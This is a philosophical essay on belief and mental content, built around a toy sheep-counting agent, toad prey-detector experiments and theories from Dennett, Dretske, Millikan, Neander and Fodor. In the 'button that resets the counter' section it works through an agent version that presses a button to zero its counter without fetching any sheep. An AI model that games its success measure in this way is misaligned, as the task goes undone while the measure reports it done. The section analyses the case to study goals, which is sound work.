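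The sheep agent is near the simple end of this series. If someone moved its gate sensor to a harbour mouth and its search routine to a rescue launch, the same counter would keep track of boats. Adding a camera on the hill, a lambing calendar and a way of hearing the shepherd's corrections would make the move much harder. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's argument, quotes his conclusion that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents its surroundings. Dennett concedes that even the rich thermostat's interpretation is unique only in practice, not in principle.

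### Would cleverer observers find no beliefs?

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that, on this account, whether something has beliefs depends on the observer. Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. So from the Martians' point of view, it seems, we would have no beliefs.

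Dennett replied that we are free to take up the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. His Martians can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But unless they see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed something real. Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a phone call. They hear a woman say that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

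In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say precisely what the Martians miss. He considered pictures made of 900 black or white dots, all showing the same five black squares but with different amounts of random noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If each dot has a 1% chance of being the wrong colour, a good code can record the errors in about 73 bits on average, and a short description of the squares completes the picture. With a 25% chance, the errors take about 730 bits. With a 50% chance, they take all 900, and describing the squares saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The quoted clause is his answer to Nozick, since a short description exists even if a Martian has no use for it.

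More than one pattern can be real in the same data. One gambler may bet on a simple pattern with many exceptions and another on a complicated pattern with few, and both may get rich. Dennett thinks the same is true of beliefs. Two interpretations of a person may predict behavior about equally well, and there may then be no fact about which is right, though how well each predicts is still a fact. He calls this view mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thinks beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. Dennett thinks there can be a pattern of belief in what people do without a similar pattern inside their heads.

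His reply is convincing about people, but less so about the thermostat and the sheep agent. The agent's behaviour each evening does follow a pattern, which other agents could share whether they counted with pebbles, gears or a chip. But "search while more have gone out than come in" already captures that pattern, and "it believes that three sheep are out and wants them home" is no shorter and predicts nothing more. The same comparison excludes the lectern, regardless of what anyone knew beforehand, because "it stays put" is shorter than any description of its beliefs.

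*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that would explain the difference. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. The thermostat and the sheep agent each have one mechanism that covers all their cases, so we don't need beliefs and desires to unify them. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves, and suggests counting a pattern as really present if a short program can interpret the physical system as having it. The sheep agent passes that test easily, because the program only has to read n. The test supports calling n a count, but doesn't show that a count is a belief.

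### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turned part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They describe a machine by its policy π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and sensor readings. They then imagine an environment ε that receives the actions and sends back readings. At some moments it also produces a success signal, which the machine may be unable to detect. The environment stands for both what we take the machine to believe about the world and what we take it to be trying to achieve. We may interpret the machine in this way if its policy is optimal for ε, meaning that for every other policy π′,

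P(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(success at least once | π′, ε).

The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, just as a person's beliefs needn't be true.

We would also expect beliefs to change sensibly, and McGregor and colleagues prove that they can. Suppose a policy is optimal for ε, and the machine acts and gets a reading. The rest of its policy is then optimal for a version of ε updated by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. We must update on the action, the reading and, surprisingly, the assumption that success hasn't happened yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

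A flock of three shows how it works. Suppose that the last two sheep squeeze in together again, so that n sticks at 1 and the agent keeps searching. Let us interpret it as trying to get all three home, with success at the moment the last one comes in, and suppose that searching costs nothing. In the environment we attribute to it, there is a 10% chance, given what the gate has registered, that two sheep came in as one. Each sweep of the pasture has a 50% chance of finding a sheep that is out there. After five fruitless sweeps, Bayes' rule applied to the readings alone gives

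P(a sheep is out) = (0.9 × 0.5⁵) / (0.9 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 0.22.

So the agent should be fairly confident that the sheep are home. But if they are, it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only if a sheep is out, and it does best to act as if one is. If we assume it hasn't already succeeded, the 0.1 drops out of the formula and the probability becomes 1. The endless search that looked like a malfunction is optimal for an agent that wants its sheep home and doesn't mind walking.

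There are other ways to interpret the same search. The agent might be certain that its gate never makes mistakes, or it might believe that if it ever departs from its rule, it will lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some imagined environment, so an interpretation of the second kind is available for anything that behaves deterministically, including a lectern. The existence of an interpretation therefore can't distinguish believers from other things. McGregor and colleagues point out that they don't yet have a way to rank interpretations, which Dennett's idea requires. Their method also doesn't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

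Their theorem covers behaviour but not the counter. Earlier work they describe assigns beliefs to internal states and requires that, whenever an input changes the state, the new beliefs follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. The counter can meet this condition. Suppose n = 2 stands for certainty that two sheep are out, and the agent takes its gate to be infallible. When the gate registers a return, Bayes' rule gives certainty that one sheep is out, and n becomes 1. But n could equally well stand for certainty about the number of sheep noses outside. The condition is fairly weak, and whenever one interpretation meets it, others do too.

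### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goals is possible. One proposal they criticise is that a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it is optimising for that goal. On this proposal, a mouse in a maze wants the cheese if it keeps turning towards it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the cheese is removed, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. However precisely we describe a goal, we can add another detail and ask whether it was part of the goal. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

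They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and because a mouse that seeks cheese may only register that it is looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

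The experiment is weak evidence. Unless the two tasks have nearly the same solution, we could find out which one a network had learned by checking which task's examples it sorts correctly. The weights determine the result, so they contain the information that the classifiers failed to extract. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may be the problem, although they think there is a more fundamental reason. The networks were also not agents pursuing anything over time.

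The empty maze shows only that some situations don't reveal what an agent wants. A sheep agent with all its sheep in the fold behaves just like one that doesn't care about sheep, but the two behave differently once three sheep go out. Similarly, even if it is hard to calculate what two mice will do, that doesn't show that neither wants the cheese.

The objection about exact descriptions is stronger. It applies the problem of sheep and noses to goals, and shows that there may be no fact about which of two closely related goals a system has. But we can move the cheese and see whether the mouse follows, and a mouse that reliably follows differs from one that doesn't, regardless of who is watching. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework we measure it with. That is compatible with Dennett's mild realism, since it can be an objective fact that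 one framework predicts a system better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures may be useful as long as people state the assumptions behind them.

### A button that resets the counter

Does the sheep agent want the sheep home or the counter at zero? On a normal evening it gets both. To test which it wants, suppose we put a button beside the gate that sets n to 0 without moving any sheep.

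The bare agent never presses the button because its rule covers only counting and searching, not because it is loyal to the sheep. If someone else presses the button while two sheep are out, the agent stops searching. An agent that cared only about the counter would do this. But if n is the agent's belief about the sheep, it now believes that they are all home, so an agent that wanted them home would stop too. Both goals fit everything the agent does, and nothing in its rule favours one over the other.

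To settle the matter, we have to let the agent press the button, and give it a way of predicting what each action will do and a way of scoring the results. Suppose that two sheep are out, and that fetching each one costs one unit of effort. The agent predicts the following:

| Action | Sheep outside afterwards | Counter afterwards | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Search until both are home | 0 | 0 | 2 |
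| Press the button | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One version of the agent loses ten points for each sheep outside and one for each unit of effort. It scores −20 for resting, −2 for searching and −20 for pressing the button, so it searches. A second version loses ten points for each unit on the counter instead of each sheep outside. It scores −20, −2 and 0, so it presses the button. If effort carried no penalty, the second version would be indifferent between searching and pressing, and might bring the sheep home every night without caring about them.

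The first version needs a model of the world that represents the flock separately from the counter, so that it can predict the number of sheep independently of the counter's reading. If its only estimate of how many sheep will be outside is what the counter will read, it will press the button too. With a model that separates them, it could also foresee that a child might press the button and cause it to stop searching too early, so it would have a reason to cover the button.

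McCarthy's account of deliberate action explains why the addition matters. He suggests that a machine's action is deliberate if the machine would have done something else had its intentions been different. He thinks such a claim has a definite truth value only within a theory that treats the relevant factors as separate variables that we can change one at a time. For example, if u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, then within the theory it is true that u would have been 5 if x had been 2. Nothing in the bare agent corresponds to changing what it wants while keeping what it believes. In the enlarged agent, we can replace the scoring and keep the predictions, and this changes the action from searching to pressing. So we can say that the version with the original scoring doesn't just want a zero, though we still can't say whether it wants sheep or noses.

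### A set point, a desire and an intention

The zero in the bare agent's rule is a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat's dial. The activity stops at that value, and the agent never weighs it against anything. Other considerations can outweigh a desire. If the last sheep were on a cliff and would take twelve units of effort to fetch, the agent that loses ten points per sheep would stay in. It would still prefer to have that sheep home and would fetch it if the path got easier, so its preference has at least the structure of a desire.

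In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention involves more than the strongest desire. He holds that a desire merely has the potential to influence what someone does, while an intention commits them to a plan. Someone with an intention has settled the question and doesn't normally reopen it without a good reason. They then have to work out how to carry out the intention, and they rule out options that don't fit with it. A shepherd who wants to search the north slope may also want to spend the evening at the inn. Once the shepherd intends to search, the inn is no longer an option, and the shepherd has to decide which path to take and whether to bring a lantern.

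The enlarged agent doesn't yet have intentions in this sense. If it recalculates its scores every minute and takes the highest-scoring action, it may set off for the hill, turn back, and set off again as its estimates fluctuate. To have something like an intention, it would have to store a plan, keep to it unless something important changes, and use it to work out the next steps and reject conflicting ones.

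McCarthy notes that David Armstrong wanted intention to include an element of servo-mechanism, meaning a commitment to get the thing done one way or another. The bare agent has a crude form of this, since it searches until n is zero. But when it searches all night for a sheep that is already in the fold, it isn't sticking to a decision, because it never had another option to consider.

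## The toad's prey detector, and what a state is about

If a sheep-counting agent's counter reads 1 when every sheep is in the fold, the agent seems to have made a mistake, but only if the counter is about sheep. Philosophers have used frogs and toads, which snap at food and at things that only look like food, to test theories of what makes a state about one thing rather than another. The toad is especially useful because biologists have found cells in its brain that respond to prey, so philosophers can ask what the activity of those particular cells is about.

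### Worms and antiworms

In the early 1960s Jörg-Peter Ewert, who studies how nervous systems produce natural behaviour, began to investigate what makes a toad hunt. *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) describes how 20 toads reacted to black stripes that circled them against a white background. A toad that takes a moving object for prey turns to face it, and turns again as the object moves on. The number of turns per minute therefore measures how much the toad treats the object as prey.

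Each stripe started as a square with 2.5 mm sides, shown 70 mm from the toad's eye. The researchers made it 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long in one direction and left the other side unchanged. A stripe lengthened in its direction of movement travelled like a crawling worm. One lengthened across that direction travelled like a worm standing on end, which the researchers called an antiworm. The toads preferred the worms, and turned less and less often towards the antiworms as these got longer. Whether a stripe is a worm or an antiworm depends on how its length relates to its movement. Ewert points out in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that a horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down.

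To measure the preference, the researchers calculated

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the response to a worm and A is the response to an antiworm of the same size. D is 1 if the toad responds only to the worm, and 0 if it has no preference. A toad that turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and twice towards the antiworm would score 28/32, or about 0.88.

The researchers then compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of six classes of nerve cell, three in the retina and three in the brain. For worms of different lengths, the firing of every class had a correlation of 0.9 with the behaviour. For antiworms, the correlation was still 0.9 for cells now known as T5.2, in the optic tectum of the midbrain, but 0.8 for one class in the retina and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the other four. On their own, these correlations are modest evidence that T5.2 cells control hunting, because they compare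 averaged curves based on only five lengths of stripe, and the cells belonged to paralysed toads.

Recordings from freely moving toads are stronger evidence. When a worm-like stripe passed close in front of a toad, a T5.2 cell fired in a rapid burst, the toad snapped, and the cell stopped firing during the snap. An antiworm of the same size produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells made toads hunt when there was nothing to catch. When the researchers destroyed a region that normally inhibits the cells, both the cells and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms.

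Ewert prefers to call these cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because they also respond to things that aren't worm-like, and their firing measures how likely an object is to fit the toad's category of prey. But he defines that category by what toads try to catch, which can include a strip of cardboard. So calling the cells prey detectors leaves open what the burst of firing represents when a toad snaps at cardboard.

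### Prey or cardboard

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that the simplest answer, that a state represents whatever causes it, makes error impossible. If worms and cardboard both make the cell fire, the firing means "prey or cardboard", and a toad that snaps at cardboard is right. The same goes for anything else that fools the toad. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B". The same problem undermines the suggestion that the sheep agent's counter represents the number of sheep outside, adjusted for uncounted pairs.

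The problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man whose talk about his childhood dog makes a friend think of a childhood cat. Talk about a dog caused the friend's thought, but the thought is about the cat. A theory of content therefore has to identify which of a state's causes the state is about.

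Most of the proposed solutions appeal to what the state is for. They belong to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of the mechanism that makes or uses it. A function here is something that selection favoured the state or mechanism for doing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is its function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. If the toad's detector has a function in the same sense, it can fail too, which allows for states that misrepresent what the toad sees.

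The sheep agent has a designer, so any content based on its purpose would come from the designer's thoughts. Suppose instead that nobody designed it, so that these theories apply to it directly. Gates and counters that differed at random ran on many farms, and each spring an automatic process copied the ones whose flocks had survived and scrapped the rest. Whether a thing with no such history could represent anything is a separate question.

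### The function of indicating

On Fred Dretske's account, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and

P(C | R) = 1,

as long as certain background conditions hold. The reading n = 3 indicates that three sheep are out, provided that sheep pass the gate singly and none dies in the pasture. A state can't indicate something false, just as smoke can't mean fire, in Grice's natural sense, where there is no fire. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

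In 1986 he tested this idea on the magnetic bacteria that he also used to separate representation from belief. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Their internal magnets still correctly indicate the direction of magnetic north at that spot, and that might be their function. If so, they haven't misrepresented where the safe water is, although they appear to have. Selection favoured bacteria whose magnets indicated safe water, and the magnets did this by indicating north, so selection seems to have favoured indicating both. The sheep agent has the same difficulty. Its counter kept track of sheep by keeping track of signals from the gate, so n = 1 may be a false report about sheep or a true one about signals.

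Dretske tried to solve this problem by appealing to learning. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of intermediate causes that its state could be about instead. Suppose the sheep agent could learn to adjust n when it heard bleating from beyond the wall, saw wool on the hill or read an ear tag. These clues have sheep in common, and most of them have nothing to do with the gate. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of clues is eventually complete.

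Tadpoles of the common toad eat plants, but according to Ewert, young toads already distinguish worms from antiworms when they come onto land, before they have caught anything. If only learning can make content definite, the toad's inborn prey detector represents nothing definite. Dretske later seems to have dropped the learning requirement for content in general, which leaves the puzzle about the bacteria unsolved.

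Ewert's recordings give some reason to think that the toad's signal is about an object and not just the light in its eye. A 2.5 mm square covers about 2 degrees of the toad's view at 70 mm and about 4 degrees at 35 mm, which is about the same as a 5 mm square at 70 mm. Cells in the retina respond to this angle, but in freely moving toads the cells in the tectum respond to the object's real size, so they must be combining the image with some clue to distance. Someone could still say that the signal is about the combination of image and clue, but "an object of a certain size" is a much simpler description of what the signal tracks.

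### What the snapping needs

Ruth Millikan starts from how a signal is used. On her theory, representations pass from a producer to a consumer, two systems that selection or learning has fitted to each other. In the toad, the visual system is the producer, and the machinery for turning and snapping is the consumer. Toads have this machinery because it fed their ancestors. The signal's meaning depends on what had to be true for snapping to feed those ancestors in the normal way, which is that there was food where they snapped. So the signal means something like "food there now", and a toad that snaps at cardboard is wrong.

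This also seems to deal with Dretske's difficulty, since the light on a toad's retina has never nourished it. The signal need not be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough for snapping to benefit toads.

The search is the consumer of the sheep agent's count. Over the years, searching saved flocks because n matched the number of sheep outside, so the agent went out when sheep were missing and came back once it had found them all. On Millikan's theory, n = 1 therefore means that one sheep is out, and it is false when all the sheep are in the fold. The count is about sheep rather than noses, because a sheep that had lost its nose would still be worth fetching, but a nose alone would not. Nor is the count about passings through the gate, because a past passing matters to the search only if the animal is still outside.

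One objection is that this method puts too much into the content. When snapping successfully fed the toad's ancestors, the food wasn't infected and no crow was waiting to eat them, so by this method the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answered that the eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of producing signals that match them.

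The philosopher Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here". Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

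Millikan accepts that the state is about snorf. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, because an animal can think there is food in some direction even though nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. That seems right about thoughts in general, but the kimu's behaviour with the flag is easier to explain if they are looking for red.

### What the detector responds to

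Karen Neander's account focuses on the system that produces a state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, she holds that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. No frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to how nutritious they are, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving". For Ewert's toads, we would add "and longer in the direction of movement". Similarly, on her view, the kimu represent red.

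On this view, a healthy toad that snaps at worm-like cardboard makes no perceptual error, because the cardboard really is small, dark and moving, even though it isn't food. Errors are still possible. A frog with brain damage may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The toads that could no longer distinguish worms from antiworms would also misrepresent the antiworms. Neander argues that this is the kind of content vision scientists need, because they explain how an animal gets from the visible features of a thing to anything else about it.

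Neander needs a further condition to rule out the light in the eye as what the state is about, since the visual system responds to that too. She says selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

Her theory concerns perception, so it applies more directly to the gate's signals than to the stored count, but its rough implications for the count are clear. The gate responds to bodies that push through it, and nothing in the pasture affects it. So n is about passings, and n = 3 is still correct if a wolf eats one of three sheep. The count isn't about noses, because a two-headed sheep pushes through only once. A goat would move the counter just as well as a sheep, so n is, more precisely, about passings of animals of a certain size.

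When the last two sheep squeeze through together, Neander's verdict depends on why the gate missed one. If the successful gates of the past could distinguish a pair from a single sheep, and this gate failed because of a worn spring, then n = 1 is false. But if no gate of this type could ever distinguish them, selection can't have favoured that ability, so n is about separate pushes on the gate. There have been 37 pushes going out and 36 coming in, so n = 1 is true.

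### Which causes depend on which

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, appeals to the way some causes of a state depend on others, rather than to history. A fox in bad light makes people think "dog" only because dogs make them think "dog". If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would too. But if people became better at recognising foxes, dogs would still make them think "dog". Since the dependence runs only one way, the thought is about dogs, and applying it to a fox is an error.

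Worms make the toad's cell fire only because they are small, dark, moving shapes. If such shapes stopped making the cell fire, worms would stop too, but if toads learned to ignore real worms, cardboard ones might still work. So the signal is about shapes, and the toad is not mistaken when it responds to cardboard. But shapes make the cell fire only by casting a certain pattern of light on the retina, and the same pattern from a screen would have the same effect. By the same reasoning, this suggests that the signal is about the pattern.

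The counter is an even clearer case. Sheep change it only through signals from the gate, and a signal would change it even if no sheep were there. So n is about signals, and n = 1 is true after the pair squeezes in. Only faults between the gate and the counter could cause errors. Fodor could reply that his theory is meant for minds that can recognise a thing in indefinitely many ways, without depending on any particular pattern of light or signal. That would allow human thoughts to be about dogs, but it wouldn't make the bare agent's counter about sheep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor's laws are about an "intact" perceiver, which seems to bring back the idea of working properly that teleosemantics tries to explain.

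The table compares the theories. Its last two columns cover the evening when two sheep came in as one and the evening when three sheep were out and a wolf ate one of them.

| Theory | The toad's signal is about | Snapping at cardboard | The count is about | n = 1, all sheep home | n = 3, one sheep eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes the state | Prey or cardboard | Right | Whatever moves the counter | Right | Right |
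| Dretske, without learning | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Millikan | Food | Wrong | Sheep outside | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Right | Passings or pushes | Depends on the gate | Right |
| Fodor | A shape or a pattern of light | Right | Signals from the gate | Right | Right |

Millikan and Neander both appeal to selection, but they disagree because selection favours a whole chain of effects. Neander gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then live on higher ground, where the pasture is better. All of these effects helped the gene to spread. Similarly, toads benefited from responding to small, dark, moving things because this got them food. The history of selection involves both the small, dark, moving things and the food, and it doesn't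 determine which of them the signal is about. Nicholas Agar proposed combining the two, so that the frog represents "small, dark, moving food".

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen authors who have tried to solve the problem since Fodor raised it. Others accept that there is no single answer. Bergman calls this position indeterminacy realism and compares it to accepting that words such as "bald" are vague. David Papineau also thinks content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. This seems reasonable for toads. Everyone can agree on what makes the cell fire and why that helps the toad, and nothing a toad does depends on whether we translate the signal as "food" or as "small, dark thing". Indeterminacy is harder to accept for people, who can find out that a small, dark thing isn't food and change their minds. Bergman argues that indeterminacy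 in simple cases need not spread to human beliefs.

### Beliefs that are neither true nor false

All these theories assume that a state directed at something can be true or false. Hutto (2013) rejects this assumption in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* He agrees that selection can make an animal's responses target certain things, but he thinks that targeting a thing is different from representing it as being a certain way. He argues that selection can't explain how two beliefs about the same thing can differ in content, like the beliefs about Dolly and about the world's most famous sheep, because selection depends on which things an animal deals with, regardless of how anyone describes them.

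Hutto discusses a dog that chases a cat up a tree and goes on barking after the cat has slipped away. People naturally say that the dog believes there is a cat in the tree. Hutto finds no principled way to decide whether, if the dog had chased a squirrel instead, it would believe that there was a squirrel in the tree, a cat, or just something to chase. He concludes that the dog does have a belief, since it is directed at a situation and acts accordingly, but that the belief has no content that could be true or false. He thinks that beliefs with content require language.

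Hutto claims that this also explains why some people seem to contradict themselves. Someone may sincerely say that all races deserve equal respect but react uneasily to some faces. On his account, this person has one belief with content, which they can state and defend, and one without content, which argument can't directly change, so the two beliefs don't contradict each other. If Hutto is right, the sheep agent's count may be directed at the flock, but it doesn't represent that three sheep are out, so it can't be false.

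In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) reply to a version of this argument that Hutto developed with Erik Myin. They say the argument makes two separate demands: content must be capable of truth and falsity, and it must present its object under one description rather than another. They accept the demand about truth and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. Her theory relies on a rule that pairs each signal with a condition, although critics assume that it builds content out of correlations.

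The sheep agent illustrates the difference. Suppose exactly twelve sheep have never been out at dusk. Then nobody could have observed a reading of 12 occurring with twelve sheep. But the rule that made past searches succeed pairs each reading with that number of sheep, so it pairs 12 with twelve sheep being out, a condition that either holds or doesn't on any given evening.

Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to provide descriptions. They point out that Millikan has another way of explaining cases like Dolly's.

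Their reply about truth is convincing if the rule is definite. Hutto and Myin already accept that tracking signals can fail to correspond to what they track. If n = 1 is definitely supposed to go with one sheep outside, and none is outside, the count seems to need nothing more to be false. But Millikan and Neander's disagreement shows that we can't assume the rule is definite. Hutto is also right that the agent, unlike a shepherd, can't think of the same sheep under two descriptions. But a state could lack this subtlety and still be wrong.

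### Noticing a mistake

On Millikan's theory, a toad that snaps at cardboard is in error because of what fed its ancestors, which the toad knows nothing about. Mark Bickhard objects that theories of this kind let an outside observer identify an error but don't explain how the creature could. Creatures learn from their mistakes, so he thinks a mistake must be something the creature itself can detect. It can't do this by comparing its inner state directly with the world, since it would need another inner state to tell what the world was like.

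*The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008) instead bases representation on action and interaction. On this view, an inner state anticipates how an interaction will go. If the toad's state anticipates that snapping will bring something edible, and the snapping doesn't, the state was false and the toad can register the failure.

Toads do stop responding to some things that aren't prey. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, studied how toads get used to a dummy they see repeatedly, and suggest that this may stop them from continually approaching leaves in the wind or objects floating on water. But a response can fade just because a sight is repeated, without the toad registering that the leaf wasn't food.

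Bickhard's requirement would be too strict if it applied to every error, because people can hold false beliefs all their lives without any means of checking them. A more plausible requirement is that a believer must be able to detect some of its errors. Even then, a failed expectation doesn't show what went wrong. Ewert found that toads snap at the front end of a black worm on a white background, but at the back end of a white worm on a black background, and then they usually miss. A toad that snaps and gets nothing may therefore have been right that there was prey and wrong about where to aim. We can also ask whether the toad expected food or only a certain taste, just as we can ask whether it saw food or a small, dark thing.

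The bare sheep agent has no expectations about its search, so nothing can disappoint it. Suppose we add the expectation that if n is above zero, a thorough search of the pasture will find a sheep. After a thorough search that finds nothing, the agent can register that something is wrong. To find out what, it needs another source of information that doesn't depend on the gate. We could give it a sensor that counts the sheep in the fold, f, and a record of the size of the flock, F. If all three numbers are right, then

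n + f = F.

On the evening when the last two of 37 sheep came in together, n is 1 and f is 37. They add up to 38, so at least one must be wrong.

The agent then has to decide which number to change. Suppose that F is correct, that the gate miscounts on one evening in 50, and that the fold sensor miscounts on one evening in 500, independently of the gate. If exactly one of them has miscounted, the probability that it was the gate is

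(0.02 × 0.998) / (0.02 × 0.998 + 0.98 × 0.002) ≈ 0.91.

So the agent should reset n to F − f, which is 0, and stop searching. It needs a rule that makes this correction, because two conflicting numbers in its memory would otherwise change nothing.

A wolf causes a different pattern. Suppose that 34 of the 37 sheep are in the fold and a wolf eats one of the three outside. At first n + f is still 37, so the agent has no reason to suspect a loss. It brings in the two survivors, which leaves n at 1 and f at 36. The sum is still 37, but the agent searches thoroughly and finds no more sheep. This time the likely explanation is that the flock has shrunk, so the agent should reduce both n and F by one.

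An agent that makes this second correction is no longer just counting passings. One more sheep has gone out than has come in, so a count of passings would correctly stay at 1, but the agent changes n to 0 because there are no more sheep to find. This is a reason, based on how the agent works now, to say that its count is about the sheep outside. The count could still be about noses, since every check the agent makes would come out the same if it were counting those.

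## A copy made by accident, and whether history matters

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise the friends, since he had never met them, and couldn't see how he could have any thoughts.

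Swampman is a problem for theories on which a state's content depends on what past selection favoured. His brain is not a product of selection, so on these theories its states have no functions and no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find this highly counter-intuitive. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman lacks both a personal history of dealing with the things he seems to think about, which was Davidson's concern, and an evolutionary history, which is hers.

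### A sheep agent from the scrapyard

Suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together a gate sensor, a counter and a search routine, wired as they are in the sheep agent, and drops the result at the edge of a farm. The next morning three sheep go out and n rises to 3. At dusk the machine searches until all three are home. It meets Yudkowsky's two conditions, tracking and use, just as well as the built agent does. But nobody designed it, and it had made no earlier searches whose success could give its count a function.

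Suppose instead that the storm left the counter at 3 and three sheep happened to be out already. The search would go just as well, but the sheep did nothing to set the counter, so it wasn't tracking them.

Swampman has states of both sorts. His apparent memories of Davidson's life are like the 3 that the storm left, and the states he gets from looking around the swamp are like the 3 that the passing sheep produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, probably everyone would agree that he can't remember a past life. The dispute is about whether he can see that the water is wet.

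### Accepting that the copy means nothing

Millikan and Karen Neander accept that he can't. Millikan argues that Swampman's organs have no functions except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and she concludes that he doesn't think at all. On this view, if two sheep squeeze past the scrapyard agent together and n stays at 1, the agent has made no mistake.

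Fred Dretske tried to make this easier to accept with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, about his old car. A storm in a junkyard produces a replica of the car, but the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Dretske says the gauge can't be broken, though people want to call it that, because nothing designed it to do anything. He suggests that if we should give up our intuition about the gauge, perhaps we should give up our intuition about Swampman's thoughts too. But the gauge does nothing useful, while the scrapyard agent's counter guides a search that brings sheep home, so someone could agree with Dretske about the gauge and still think the counter represents something.

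Millikan gives two reasons why the disagreement is about more than how to use the word "thought". One is that a science needs kinds whose members are alike for a good reason. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs share a history of copied genes and continuing selection. Swampman is like Davidson because their molecules have the same arrangement, but he shares no such history with humans, so human psychology doesn't cover him.

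This is less convincing for the scrapyard agent. Its rule takes three lines to write, and anyone who knows a device follows that rule can predict that it will search all night after a miscount, wherever the device came from. Millikan could reply that this prediction follows from the rule by logic alone, and that the rule doesn't tell us whether the device will rust. But talk of content was supposed to help us predict the searching.

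Her other reason is that present abilities can't determine what a thought is about. Millikan argues that we can't say Swampman's thought is about apples just because apples would cause it, since what would cause it depends on the situation. If growers replaced every apple with an oblong, orange variety, apples would no longer cause the thought. At a testing ground for mechanical rabbits, the machines would make him think "rabbit". We would like to exclude such situations as abnormal, but without a history, no conditions are normal for him.

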